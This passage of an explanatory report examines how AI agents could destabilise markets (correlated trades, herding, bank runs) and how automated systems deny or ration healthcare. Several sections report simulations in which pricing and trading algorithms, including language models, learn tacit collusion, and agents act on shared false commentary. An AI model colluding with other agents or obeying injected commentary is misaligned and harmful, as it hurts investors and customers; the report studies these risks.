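| 8 | 0.0026 | 0.0114 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0100 |

Two independent models would have a variance of 0.0105, so a thousand correlated models cancel out individual quirks about as well as two independent ones. When Ross and colleagues drew random groups of two to eight models from their panel, the results followed the curve closely.

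To measure the correlation, they gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, removed the part that the gap predicted, and compared what remained for all 21 pairs of models. The remainders were more similar in pairs of more capable models. A pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same company together accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in similarity using one general measure of capability, and 58 per cent using another. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. A regulator who told banks to buy from different suppliers might therefore get less diversity than expected.

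These statistics are less reliable than they look. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model affects many of the results. Weaker models may also give more erratic answers, which would lower their correlation with every other model even if their underlying tendencies were the same. Ross and colleagues removed only the effect of the gap, so two models that both reacted sensibly to the same analyst would also count as correlated.

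A rise in correlation need not raise the floor either, because the floor also depends on *σ²*. If a better generation of models moved *ρ* from 0.3 to 0.5 but halved *σ²* from 0.021, the floor would fall from 0.0063 to about 0.0053. Ross and colleagues accept that both quantities can change with capability, so to support their argument they need evidence about how *σ²* changes as well as their evidence that the correlation rises.

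Ross and colleagues then built a simulated market in one asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. Copies of a single AI model traded alongside "noise traders", simple programs that bought and sold at random. The AI agents saw the price, their own cash and holdings, and an approximate figure for the true value. With all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as the share of AI traders grew. The agents' similarity helped because they were all responding to roughly correct information. Ross and colleagues add that AI trading amplified instability at its peak, even though average accuracy improved.

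With only AI traders in the market, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the least capable of the three models, kept prices closest to value. It left an average gap of about 1.33, compared with 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini closed gaps faster because it placed larger orders for each dollar of mispricing. Three models are far too few to establish a rule, but in this market, trading more heavily on mispricing evidently mattered more than general ability.

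In the most alarming test, Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same eight pieces of commentary each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When the true value jumped to 120, an agent that believed the commentary would have estimated it at about 92 to 96. With the price still near 100, it would have sold when it should have bought. In markets with only AI traders, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. Only 42 per cent of Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 54 per cent of Haiku's and 68 per cent of Gemini's. With neutral commentary, the figure was 100 per cent for all three.

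The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment measured obedience as much as gullibility. Ross and colleagues ran each condition with only three random starting points (five in the market without commentary) and did not run the same test on human traders. Real markets also contain sceptics who make money by betting against a false story. The experiment does show that agents can trade well on accurate information and very badly when they all receive the same false information. A bank that tested its own agent only on accurate data would not discover this.

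If every fund used the same general AI, *ρ* would move towards 1, and a market of thousands of funds would be almost as erratic as a single trader. Differences in clients' instructions would reduce this effect. A general AI might also be better at recognising false commentary, but there is little support for this in these experiments, where the strongest of the three models got the direction wrong most often.

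### Do AI agents follow the crowd?

Two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee (2025), obtained a more reassuring result. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* repeats a 2009 laboratory study by Cipriani and Guarino, with language models in place of its 32 financial professionals. Each participant gets a private clue about whether an asset is worth a lot or a little, sees how earlier participants have traded, and then decides what to do. A participant who ignores the clue and copies the others is herding. If enough participants herd, later purchases contain no new information, and the price can rise based on only the first few clues.

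| | AI agents | Human professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions based on the private clue | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions in an information cascade, where participants disregard their own clue because of what others did | 0–9% | About 20% |

When the AI agents did disregard their clues, they traded against the trend. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by people following one another.

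Two changes to the experiment weakened or reversed this result. In the original version, the agents relied too heavily on their clues and ignored the information in others' trades. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, the agents followed others when that was the profitable choice, though they remained reluctant. A firm that used AI for trading would probably give it similar guidance. Even profitable herding can destabilise a market, because it concentrates orders on one side and can speed up a price movement that later reverses.

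For the other change, Hansen and Lee swapped the meanings of two colours. The agents behaved normally when green meant the asset was probably valuable and red meant it probably wasn't. After the swap, they made very few rational decisions, even though the instructions explained what each colour meant. An association learned from human writing had apparently overridden the instructions. A quirk like this in a widely used model could affect thousands of accounts at once.

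Ross and colleagues' finding that AI agents make correlated trades is compatible with Hansen and Lee's finding that they decide independently. If 1,000 agents ignore the crowd and each relies on its own reading of the same news report, they may all sell in the same minute without herding. Hansen and Lee's experiment gave participants separate clues, which made independent decisions look different from one another. Hansen and Lee say they did not examine the effects of many firms using similar models. They also used models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3, which are much weaker than those available in late 2026.

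People can crowd into the same trades without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes hedge funds that used a lot of borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. When some of them reduced their positions, they contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs, but the effect on other markets was limited. The simulations may overstate the danger because they have only one asset, so selling pressure cannot spread out across markets. Crowded trades do harm when the sellers are large compared with the available buyers, which is not always the case.

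Central banks want to know which features of an agent's design make such crowding more likely. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on a simulated market in which AI agents act as portfolio managers. To find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike, the project will compare the agents with managers that follow fixed rules and examine how the agents interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to constraints over time. The work was still under way in June 2026.

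Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that Breeden, the Bank of England deputy governor, had this project in mind when she warned that agents responding in the same way to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. In the same speech, *Agents of change*, she predicted a financial system in which agents devise trading strategies as well as carry them out.

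How quickly that happens will depend on whether such agents make money, and the research on this is patchy. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies, 80 of which tested an agent's actual trading decisions, mostly on past data or in a simulation or benchmark. Only 47 of the 80 stated their transaction costs, though fees can wipe out the apparent profits of a strategy that trades hundreds of times a day. Only 48 controlled for survivorship bias, which makes a strategy look better than it is because it was tested only on companies that are still in business. If agents turn out to be less profitable than the literature suggests, firms may never give them enough money to move a market.

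### Bank runs and the time left to respond

Banks are fragile for a different reason. They promise to return deposits on demand but lend most of the money for years. A simple example, ignoring deposit insurance and the bank's own capital, shows why a sound bank can fail. Suppose a bank has £100 million of deposits, £20 million in cash and £80 million in good loans. If it has to sell loans quickly, it gets only 75p for each pound of their value.

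| Deposits withdrawn | Loans the bank must sell | Loans left | Deposits left | What remains for each £1 still in the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20 million | None | £80 million | £80 million | £1.00 |
| £50 million | £40 million | £40 million | £50 million | 80p |
| £80 million | £80 million | None | £20 million | Nothing |

A depositor has no reason to leave if they expect the others to stay, especially if the account pays interest. But if they expect others to withdraw more than £20 million, they should try to get out first, even if they are certain that the loans are good. Either expectation comes true if enough depositors share it, so economists treat a run as a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, one in which everybody stays and one in which everybody runs. Deposit insurance removes much of the reason to run, but large balances usually exceed the insured limit.

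Faster withdrawals also leave less time to rescue the bank. Suppose the bank could borrow from the central bank against its loans, but needs six hours to arrange it. If depositors withdraw £2 million an hour, the bank's cash lasts ten hours and the borrowed money arrives in time. At £10 million an hour, the cash lasts two hours, and the bank would need £60 million in cash to survive until the borrowed money arrived. At £60 million an hour, the cash lasts 20 minutes and all the deposits would be gone in 100 minutes. To be safe, the bank would then have to keep the full £100 million of deposits in cash, so it couldn't lend any of it.

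Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents might move deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). This could happen even without panic. Customers might ask their agents to keep savings wherever the interest rate is highest or the risk lowest, and many agents could then react to the same small change at the same time.

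The bank's own systems also limit how fast money can leave. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) includes this limit in a simulation whose depositors are language models. The simulated banks can process only so many withdrawals at a time, and they pay from cash first, then by selling assets at a discount. In the example above, a bank that could process no more than £10 million an hour would have two hours, however fast its customers' agents acted. A processing limit gives the bank more time, but the delay might also frighten other depositors into joining the queue.

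Sceptics doubt that agents will cause bank runs soon. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, points to technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Many people leave their savings in low-interest accounts for years, and the European consumers in the Signicat survey were reluctant to let an AI even open an account. Such inertia is a good reason to expect little trouble in the near future, but it is a poor long-term safeguard because a customer who gives an agent standing permission to move money has to act only once, rather than for every transfer.

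It is harder to say whether AI depositors would run more readily than people. The closest test is four economists' simulation of mutual fund investors, summarised in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, May 2026). One kind of AI was prone to extreme behaviour resembling a bank run, while another was less prone to it but harder to predict. The European Central Bank published the work, but the views are the economists' own.

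*Ex Machina*, the full paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, explains the difference. Investors choose whether to take their money out of a fund before its investment pays off. Leaving becomes more attractive as others leave, as in a bank run. In theory, everyone should stay if the investment is very good and leave if it is very bad. For investments in between, either outcome can sustain itself.

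Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that have earned the highest rewards. These investors coordinated well. But when Anand and colleagues added a risk that the fund would default, the investors left far too often, even when staying would have earned them more.

The cause is what psychologists call the hot stove effect, after the idea that someone who touches a hot stove once avoids cold ones too. As an invented example, suppose that leaving always pays 1, while staying pays 1.2 with 95 per cent probability and nothing if there is a default. Staying is better, with an average payoff of 1.14. Suppose also that a Q-learner's estimate for staying has reached 1.14, and that it adjusts the estimate by, say, a fifth of the gap between each result and the estimate. After one default, the estimate becomes 1.14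 + 0.2 × (0 − 1.14), or about 0.91. Leaving now looks better, so the program rarely stays and seldom gets the good results that would correct its estimate.

The other simulated investors were language models, which reasoned about the average outcome and mostly ignored the risk of default, as they should according to the theory. They did worse in the middle range, where the right choice depends on what other investors will do. Copies of the same model with the same instructions reached different conclusions about what the others would do, so some left and others stayed. When Anand and colleagues gave each copy a slightly different private signal about the fund's prospects, as real investors might have, their behaviour became more consistent and came close to the theoretical prediction.

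Customers are more likely to give their savings to an agent built on a language model than to a bare Q-learner, so the language-model results matter more for bank deposits. These results are moderately encouraging because the language-model investors did not run without a reason. Their unpredictability would still make it harder for a bank to decide how much cash to hold. Anand and colleagues argue that their findings extend to bank runs, currency attacks and runs on stablecoins (digital tokens that are supposed to keep a fixed value), because all have the same basic structure. They did not model a bank's payment limits or a central bank's rescue, and the example above suggests both would matter a great deal.

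Business Quarter reports that in November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information or interact with one another. The committee said that autonomous AI could add to volatility and to pressure on institutions' liquidity as its use spreads through payments, trading and investment. The Bank also said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of them.

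### High prices without an agreement

The two banks in the earlier payoff table could restrain each other if each expected the other to retaliate in later years. Sellers can use the same restraint to keep prices high. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers never communicate about it, and pricing programs can learn to do it.

Suppose two sellers each earn £10 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns £15 that day and its rival earns £2. If both charge the low price, each earns £6. A seller that undercuts, and whose rival then also charges the low price, earns £21 over two days (15 + 6), compared with £20 for keeping its price high. Over three days it earns £27, compared with £30. A program that maximises its earnings over two days will therefore undercut, while one that maximises them over three days will not. A program can learn to keep its price high without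 any concept of a cartel. It only has to try price cuts against a rival that responds with its own, record the results and stop cutting.

Anand and colleagues trace the evidence that autonomous programs can collude to a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues. It found that Q-learning programs reliably learned to collude in a simple simulated market where a few sellers repeatedly set prices. Later researchers found related behaviour in auctions and in programs that use more complex learning methods. Fish and colleagues (2024) found that language models also learned to collude when they repeatedly set prices against one another.

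Hansen and Lee describe simulations of financial trading by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which algorithms coordinated their decisions and earned more than competition should have allowed. Each algorithm might trade less aggressively on its information so that all of them can profit from it for longer. Other investors would then get slightly worse prices. This wouldn't cause a crash, and no single trade would look suspicious.

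All this evidence comes from simulated markets. Real sellers face new competitors, changing costs and customers who shop around, any of which can break a pattern before a program has learned it. Coordination also doesn't always benefit the programs. In Anand and colleagues' simulation, Q-learning investors coordinated on leaving the fund, which made them all worse off.

Greater capability could make tacit collusion easier, since a seller in the example above needs to look only one more day ahead to stop cutting its prices. People would also be slower to notice the harm than they were with the flash crash, which everyone in the market could see within minutes, because a price that has been 10 per cent too high for five years looks normal.

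## How can automated decisions cut people off from healthcare?

Wrong decisions about healthcare can go unnoticed for as long as inflated prices do, because each patient sees only one of them. Automated systems now affect three kinds of decision:

- payment, or whether an insurer or a government covers the cost of care;
- priority, or who gets scarce care first;
- treatment, or what care a patient receives.

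When an automated system makes a mistake about payment, someone is left with a bill or without care. When it makes a mistake about which patients get priority, it usually moves care from one patient to another, so the total amount of care can look right. In treatment decisions, wrongly recommending a drug can be worse than wrongly advising against one, because the patient takes the drug.

### How a forecast becomes a refusal

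Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, lets its members choose a private plan, known as Medicare Advantage. The insurer receives a largely fixed sum for each member, so it saves money when a patient leaves a nursing home early. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, owns naviHealth, whose program nH Predict estimates how many days of care each new patient will need by comparing them with about six million earlier patients.

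Such an estimate helps staff plan a discharge, but it becomes a refusal if the insurer treats it as a limit. Even an accurate average makes a poor limit. Suppose ten similar patients need 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20, 27 and 40 days of care, and the forecast for each is the correct average of 18 days. If the insurer stops paying for all of them after day 18, seven patients lose nothing and the other three lose 2, 9 and 22 days of coverage.

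Pressure on staff can turn an estimate into a limit without anyone changing the software. naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. On an 18-day forecast, 1 per cent is about four hours. If the target applied to an average, a case manager might balance one long stay against several short ones, but would then have a reason to end other patients' care early.

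### What the courts have and have not decided

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family thought he needed more and paid for nearly a year of care themselves, until he died. His estate leads a proposed class action, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to refuse claims without human review.

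UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It has described the program as a guide that helps staff and families plan care, and says coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced several of the state-law claims, but he let those based on the insurance contract proceed, according to Midpage's case summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). The contract matters because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinicians would make coverage decisions, as the lawyers Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*. The outcome could therefore depend on whether clinicians actually made the decisions, regardless of how accurate nH Predict's forecasts were.

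In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, how the company oversaw its use of AI and whether it designed the program to replace doctors' judgement. She refused requests for financial data about the program and for documents on naviHealth employees' incentives to use it, according to The National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026). The second refusal hurts the plaintiffs because the alleged 1 per cent target is their best explanation of how the program's estimates became limits on care.

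The most recent dispute is about damages. UnitedHealth wants to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the company had missed the deadline for new defences by more than a year. The court nevertheless let UnitedHealth amend its answer on 1 September, and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). At that point, nearly three years after the estate sued, no court had found that nH Predict caused any wrongful refusal.

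*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, used insurers' own records to calculate how often UnitedHealthcare refused requests for post-acute care, which patients need after they leave hospital. The refusal rate rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 16.3 per cent in 2021 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. UnitedHealthcare was automating its reviews during those years, which fits the plaintiffs' account. But insurers also relaxed their rules early in the pandemic, so part of the rise may be a return to normal, and the figures do not separate the two causes.

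### A refusal every 1.2 seconds

Cigna, another large insurer, has a much cruder system called PxDx. It checks the diagnosis on a bill against a list of those Cigna accepts for that test or procedure. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, a company doctor can refuse the claim in a batch with many others. An investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), reported that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

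At 1.2 seconds per claim, the refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total, compared with 25,000 hours if the doctors had spent five minutes on each. A doctor signed each refusal, so none was strictly an autonomous decision, but the doctors could not have read the medical files in that time.

Cigna says that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures and does not deny anyone care, because the check happens after treatment. This timing is a fair distinction from nH Predict, but a patient who unexpectedly has to pay for one test may well avoid the next. On 30 October 2026, patients suing Cigna asked a California federal court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). Their claims about PxDx remain allegations.

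### The Arkansas home-care formula

A government can do the same damage without a profit motive. Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In 2016 the state handed the decision to an algorithm that sorted people into categories, based on about 60 symptoms and other facts about their condition, and gave each category a fixed number of hours.

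*What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Lecher, 2018), an article in The Verge, describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. Her care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The nurse who assessed her could not explain why. Scoring three instead of four on a few questions could reduce a person's care by dozens of hours a month.

Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, noticed the pattern because many people called his office with the same complaint. He sued, which forced the state to disclose how the algorithm worked. The disclosure exposed two mistakes that state officials had not known about. The version in use did not account properly for diabetes, and it coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. In 2018 a judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the algorithm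 because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. As in the UnitedHealth case, the legal question was narrower than whether the software worked.

### Few patients appeal

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that patients who appealed against these refusals won about 90 per cent of the time, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. The lawsuit bases its widely quoted "90% error rate" on the first figure alone. Out of 100,000 refusals, the two figures imply 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody has tested the other 99,800, so the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

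The 90 per cent figure is probably too high for refusals in general, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor sends documents that the insurer had not seen. But some of the sickest patients are too ill to appeal.

HEALTH CARE un-covered also gives figures that do not depend on the lawsuit and cover all Medicare Advantage insurers. In 2023 these insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay, and refused 3.2 million requests. Patients and doctors appealed against about 12 per cent of the refusals and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals. Nobody challenged the other 2.8 million or so. If only one in ten of those was wrong, about 280,000 unchallenged refusals denied patients cover they were entitled to, almost as many as the 307,000 or so overturned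 on appeal.

The same figures show why appeals do little to deter an insurer from refusing too much care. If patients appeal against 12 per cent of refusals and win 80 per cent of those appeals, about 90 per cent of all refusals stand. The insurer keeps most of the savings, and when it loses an appeal, it covers care it should have covered anyway.

### An AI gatekeeper in public Medicare

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required prior authorisation until 2026. On 1 January it began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in which private companies use AI to help review requests. The pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*. RISE's *New report* notes that it applies to treatments such as skin substitutes, implants that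 stimulate nerves, and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis, but excludes care that would be risky to delay. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, so they earn more when they approve fewer requests.

In early results from Texas, about 62 per cent of requests were approved at first and 84 per cent after doctors reviewed the rest, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Doctors therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that the first stage held back. Either the first stage was wrong about most of those requests, or the companies designed it to pass anything doubtful to a doctor, which would be sensible. Either way, the doctors' review kept many patients from losing cover. Medicare Advantage plans often approve more than 90 per cent of requests, but they review a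 different mix of treatments. The Texas figures cover only one state over a short period.

Patients in Washington State have also waited longer for care under WISeR, according to the Office of Senator Cantwell's *Snapshot Report*, which uses data that the state's hospital association collected from 16 hospitals. Neither source is neutral, since Senator Cantwell opposes the pilot and hospitals lose money when it refuses a procedure. Georgetown CHIR also mentions analyses that predict a modest overall effect, because few patients need the treatments WISeR covers.

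A doctor can resubmit a refused WISeR request with more detail. A formal appeal is harder because the doctor must first perform the procedure without approval, bill Medicare and wait for it to refuse payment, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. Many doctors will not risk that for an expensive implant. A low number of appeals under WISeR would therefore be poor evidence that its refusals are correct. In June, six months into the pilot, the Office of Representative DelBene (2026) published a letter in which members of Congress asked Medicare how many requests WISeR had approved, refused and dismissed in each state, and how often anyone appealed.

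### Predicting cost in place of illness

The best study of a priority decision is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use a commercial algorithm to score patients by risk. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3 per cent of scores qualified automatically, and doctors could consider others above the 55th percentile.

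The algorithm's makers trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, reasonably assuming that sicker people cost more. It did not use race. But Black patients in the data cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had more trouble getting care. The algorithm predicted these lower costs correctly, so it gave Black patients scores that were too low for how ill they were. Among patients who only just qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

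Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those who qualified automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients rose to 46.5 per cent.

They also trained three models of their own on the same data, changing only what each model predicted.

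| What the model predicted | Black patients among the top 3% of scores |
|---|---|
| Total cost of care | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The company that made the algorithm repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and also found that, at equal risk scores, Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients, 48,772 more in total. When the company and the researchers changed the algorithm to predict a combination of cost and health, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

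The fault was that people chose cost as what the algorithm should predict. An auditor who checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs accurately would have passed it for both groups, and a better model of cost would not have fixed the problem.

### Who gets the liver?

Obermeyer and colleagues found an error that almost everyone wanted to fix. The dispute over how the UK allocates livers for transplant is harder to resolve because it is partly about values. Since 2018, the National Health Service (NHS) has ranked most adults waiting for a liver from a deceased donor by a Transplant Benefit Score. The score estimates how much longer a patient would live with the liver than without it, counting only the next five years.

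The five-year limit matters a great deal for younger patients. In a hypothetical example, a 30-year-old would live 1.5 years without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a 62-year-old would live six months without one and 12 years with one.

| | Benefit over a lifetime | Benefit counted over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 30 | 28.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Patient aged 62 | 11.5 years | 4.5 years |

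In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues (2024) criticize the algorithm's score because it would offer a liver to the older of two patients, although the younger one would gain 17 more years from it. Their article followed a Financial Times investigation into younger patients who had waited a long time while their scores stayed low.

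NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, has defended it by saying that fewer people now die while waiting. The older patient in the example has the more urgent need. Forecasts over five years are also more reliable than forecasts over 30, and a score that counted whole lifetimes would put most older patients at the back of the queue. A reasonable person could prefer either rule. But a patient with a low score has to challenge a formula that a committee chose years earlier, instead of asking a surgeon to explain the decision and arguing against it.

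### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

AI has come closest to acting alone in treatment decisions. In January 2026 Utah suspended some of its rules so that Doctronic, an AI company, could renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The program covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes injections, pain management drugs and ADHD drugs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The patient answers questions and pays $4, and if the software approves the renewal, it sends it to a pharmacy. The software cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and it refers doubtful cases to a doctor.

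Doctors' supervision of Doctronic's prescription-renewal software shrinks in stages. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains that doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything reaches the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the software works on its own unless its rules call for a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase in August, with a doctor approving each renewal, although headlines in January had described AI prescribing without doctors. Results from that phase show how good the software's recommendations are, but not how well patients do when nobody checks them.

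The state published the first five months of results in May. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The software did not recommend renewal in the other 28 per cent. Doctors agreed with 69 per cent of those decisions and thought the rest were too cautious.

Doctronic prefers to quote 97 per cent agreement, a figure that counts a renewal as sound if either of two doctors approved it. The second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so could reverse the first doctor's objections but not their approvals. For a patient taking the drug, the 9 per cent of renewals that the first doctor questioned is at least as informative, although a request for more information does not always mean that the renewal was dangerous.

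Later results were less favourable. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to data that Nonalgorithmic cites from the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns after both doctors disagreed with the software. The company reports no adverse events. Even if that is right, 600 renewals are too few to rule out rare harm. Software that seriously harmed one patient in 200 would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 600 renewals without seriously harming anyone. At that rate, it would seriously harm about 5,000 patients over a million renewals.

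Critics worry most about patient information the software cannot access. Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, pointed out that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Some other drugs on the list require regular blood tests. Four researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine found no public evidence that the software can access test results or doctors' notes, and wrote that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic). Human doctors also sometimes renew prescriptions without the full record. In considering whether to make access to records a condition of the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) therefore compares the software with ordinary practice as well as ideal practice.

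The medical board asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. This was a good reason, but it will no longer apply once the software works alone. The state did remove some drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also lets the state end the agreement at any time and for any reason. An injured patient keeps the right to sue, though Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic's terms limit damages and send disputes to private arbitration.

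Utah went further in October, when a company called Nolla Health began using AI to issue first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Each prescription carries a clinician's name even though no clinician wrote it. A doctor checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued and the next 400 within a week or so. After that, a doctor checks 10 per cent of them once a month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A new fault could then affect prescriptions for a month before a doctor checked any of them. That is a small risk with a cream that dries the skin, but it would be a much larger one with a blood thinner.

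### Could automation widen access?

The comparison so far has been between software and an available doctor, but many patients don't have one. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, said in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) that up to 40 per cent of the people who provide healthcare today will have retired by 2035. He does not think new staff are being trained fast enough to replace them. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300.

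Missed medicine also kills people. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their drugs as prescribed, and that difficulty getting the prescription accounts for about 30 per cent of the problem. Taken at face value, his figures imply that this difficulty causes about 37,500 deaths a year. But Pavelle includes people who cannot afford the drug, whom a faster renewal would not help, and he has a product to sell. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report written about three months into the pilot, cites anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages, but says that robust evidence of benefit does not yet exist.

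The case that automation improves access is still strong when the software can only approve a request or refer it to a clinician. Such a system is much less likely to cut people off than one that can refuse. When Doctronic's software declines a renewal, for example, it passes the patient to a doctor, which is where the patient would have been without it. An insurer's software that ends a nursing-home stay, by contrast, takes away care the patient already had. Some laws already require a clinician to decide refusals. However, a wrong approval can still hurt the patient, and the protection disappears if clinics respond to the software by employing fewer doctors to take referrals.

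### Why this harm is harder to see than a crash

In the flash crash, the falling price triggered the exchange to pause trading. Wrongful refusals of coverage don't move a price that could trigger a similar pause. Each one reaches a single household, whose members may assume that the insurer knows the rules.

The insurer in the earlier example handles 10,000 requests a day and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of them. If a software update doubles that rate to 4 per cent, it adds 200 wrong refusals a day. If 12 per cent of those patients appeal, the insurer receives 24 extra appeals a day and should notice within a week. If only 0.2 per cent appeal, it receives two extra appeals every five days, which nobody would distinguish from chance, even though the fault is just as serious.

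One refusal of cover does not trigger another, as sales do in a market crash, so the harm grows only in proportion to time. But the healthcare cases last a long time. Lokken lost his cover in 2022, and his estate won access to documents about the software in 2026. Repaying the money after four years would not make up for the weeks in which Lokken, who was 91, might have learned to walk again.

In principle, a regulator could require insurers to report refusals every day and automatically pause any program whose refusal rate jumped. This would catch a sudden fault like the one above, but it would not have caught the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which had been unfair from the start and never changed.

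### What a general AI would change

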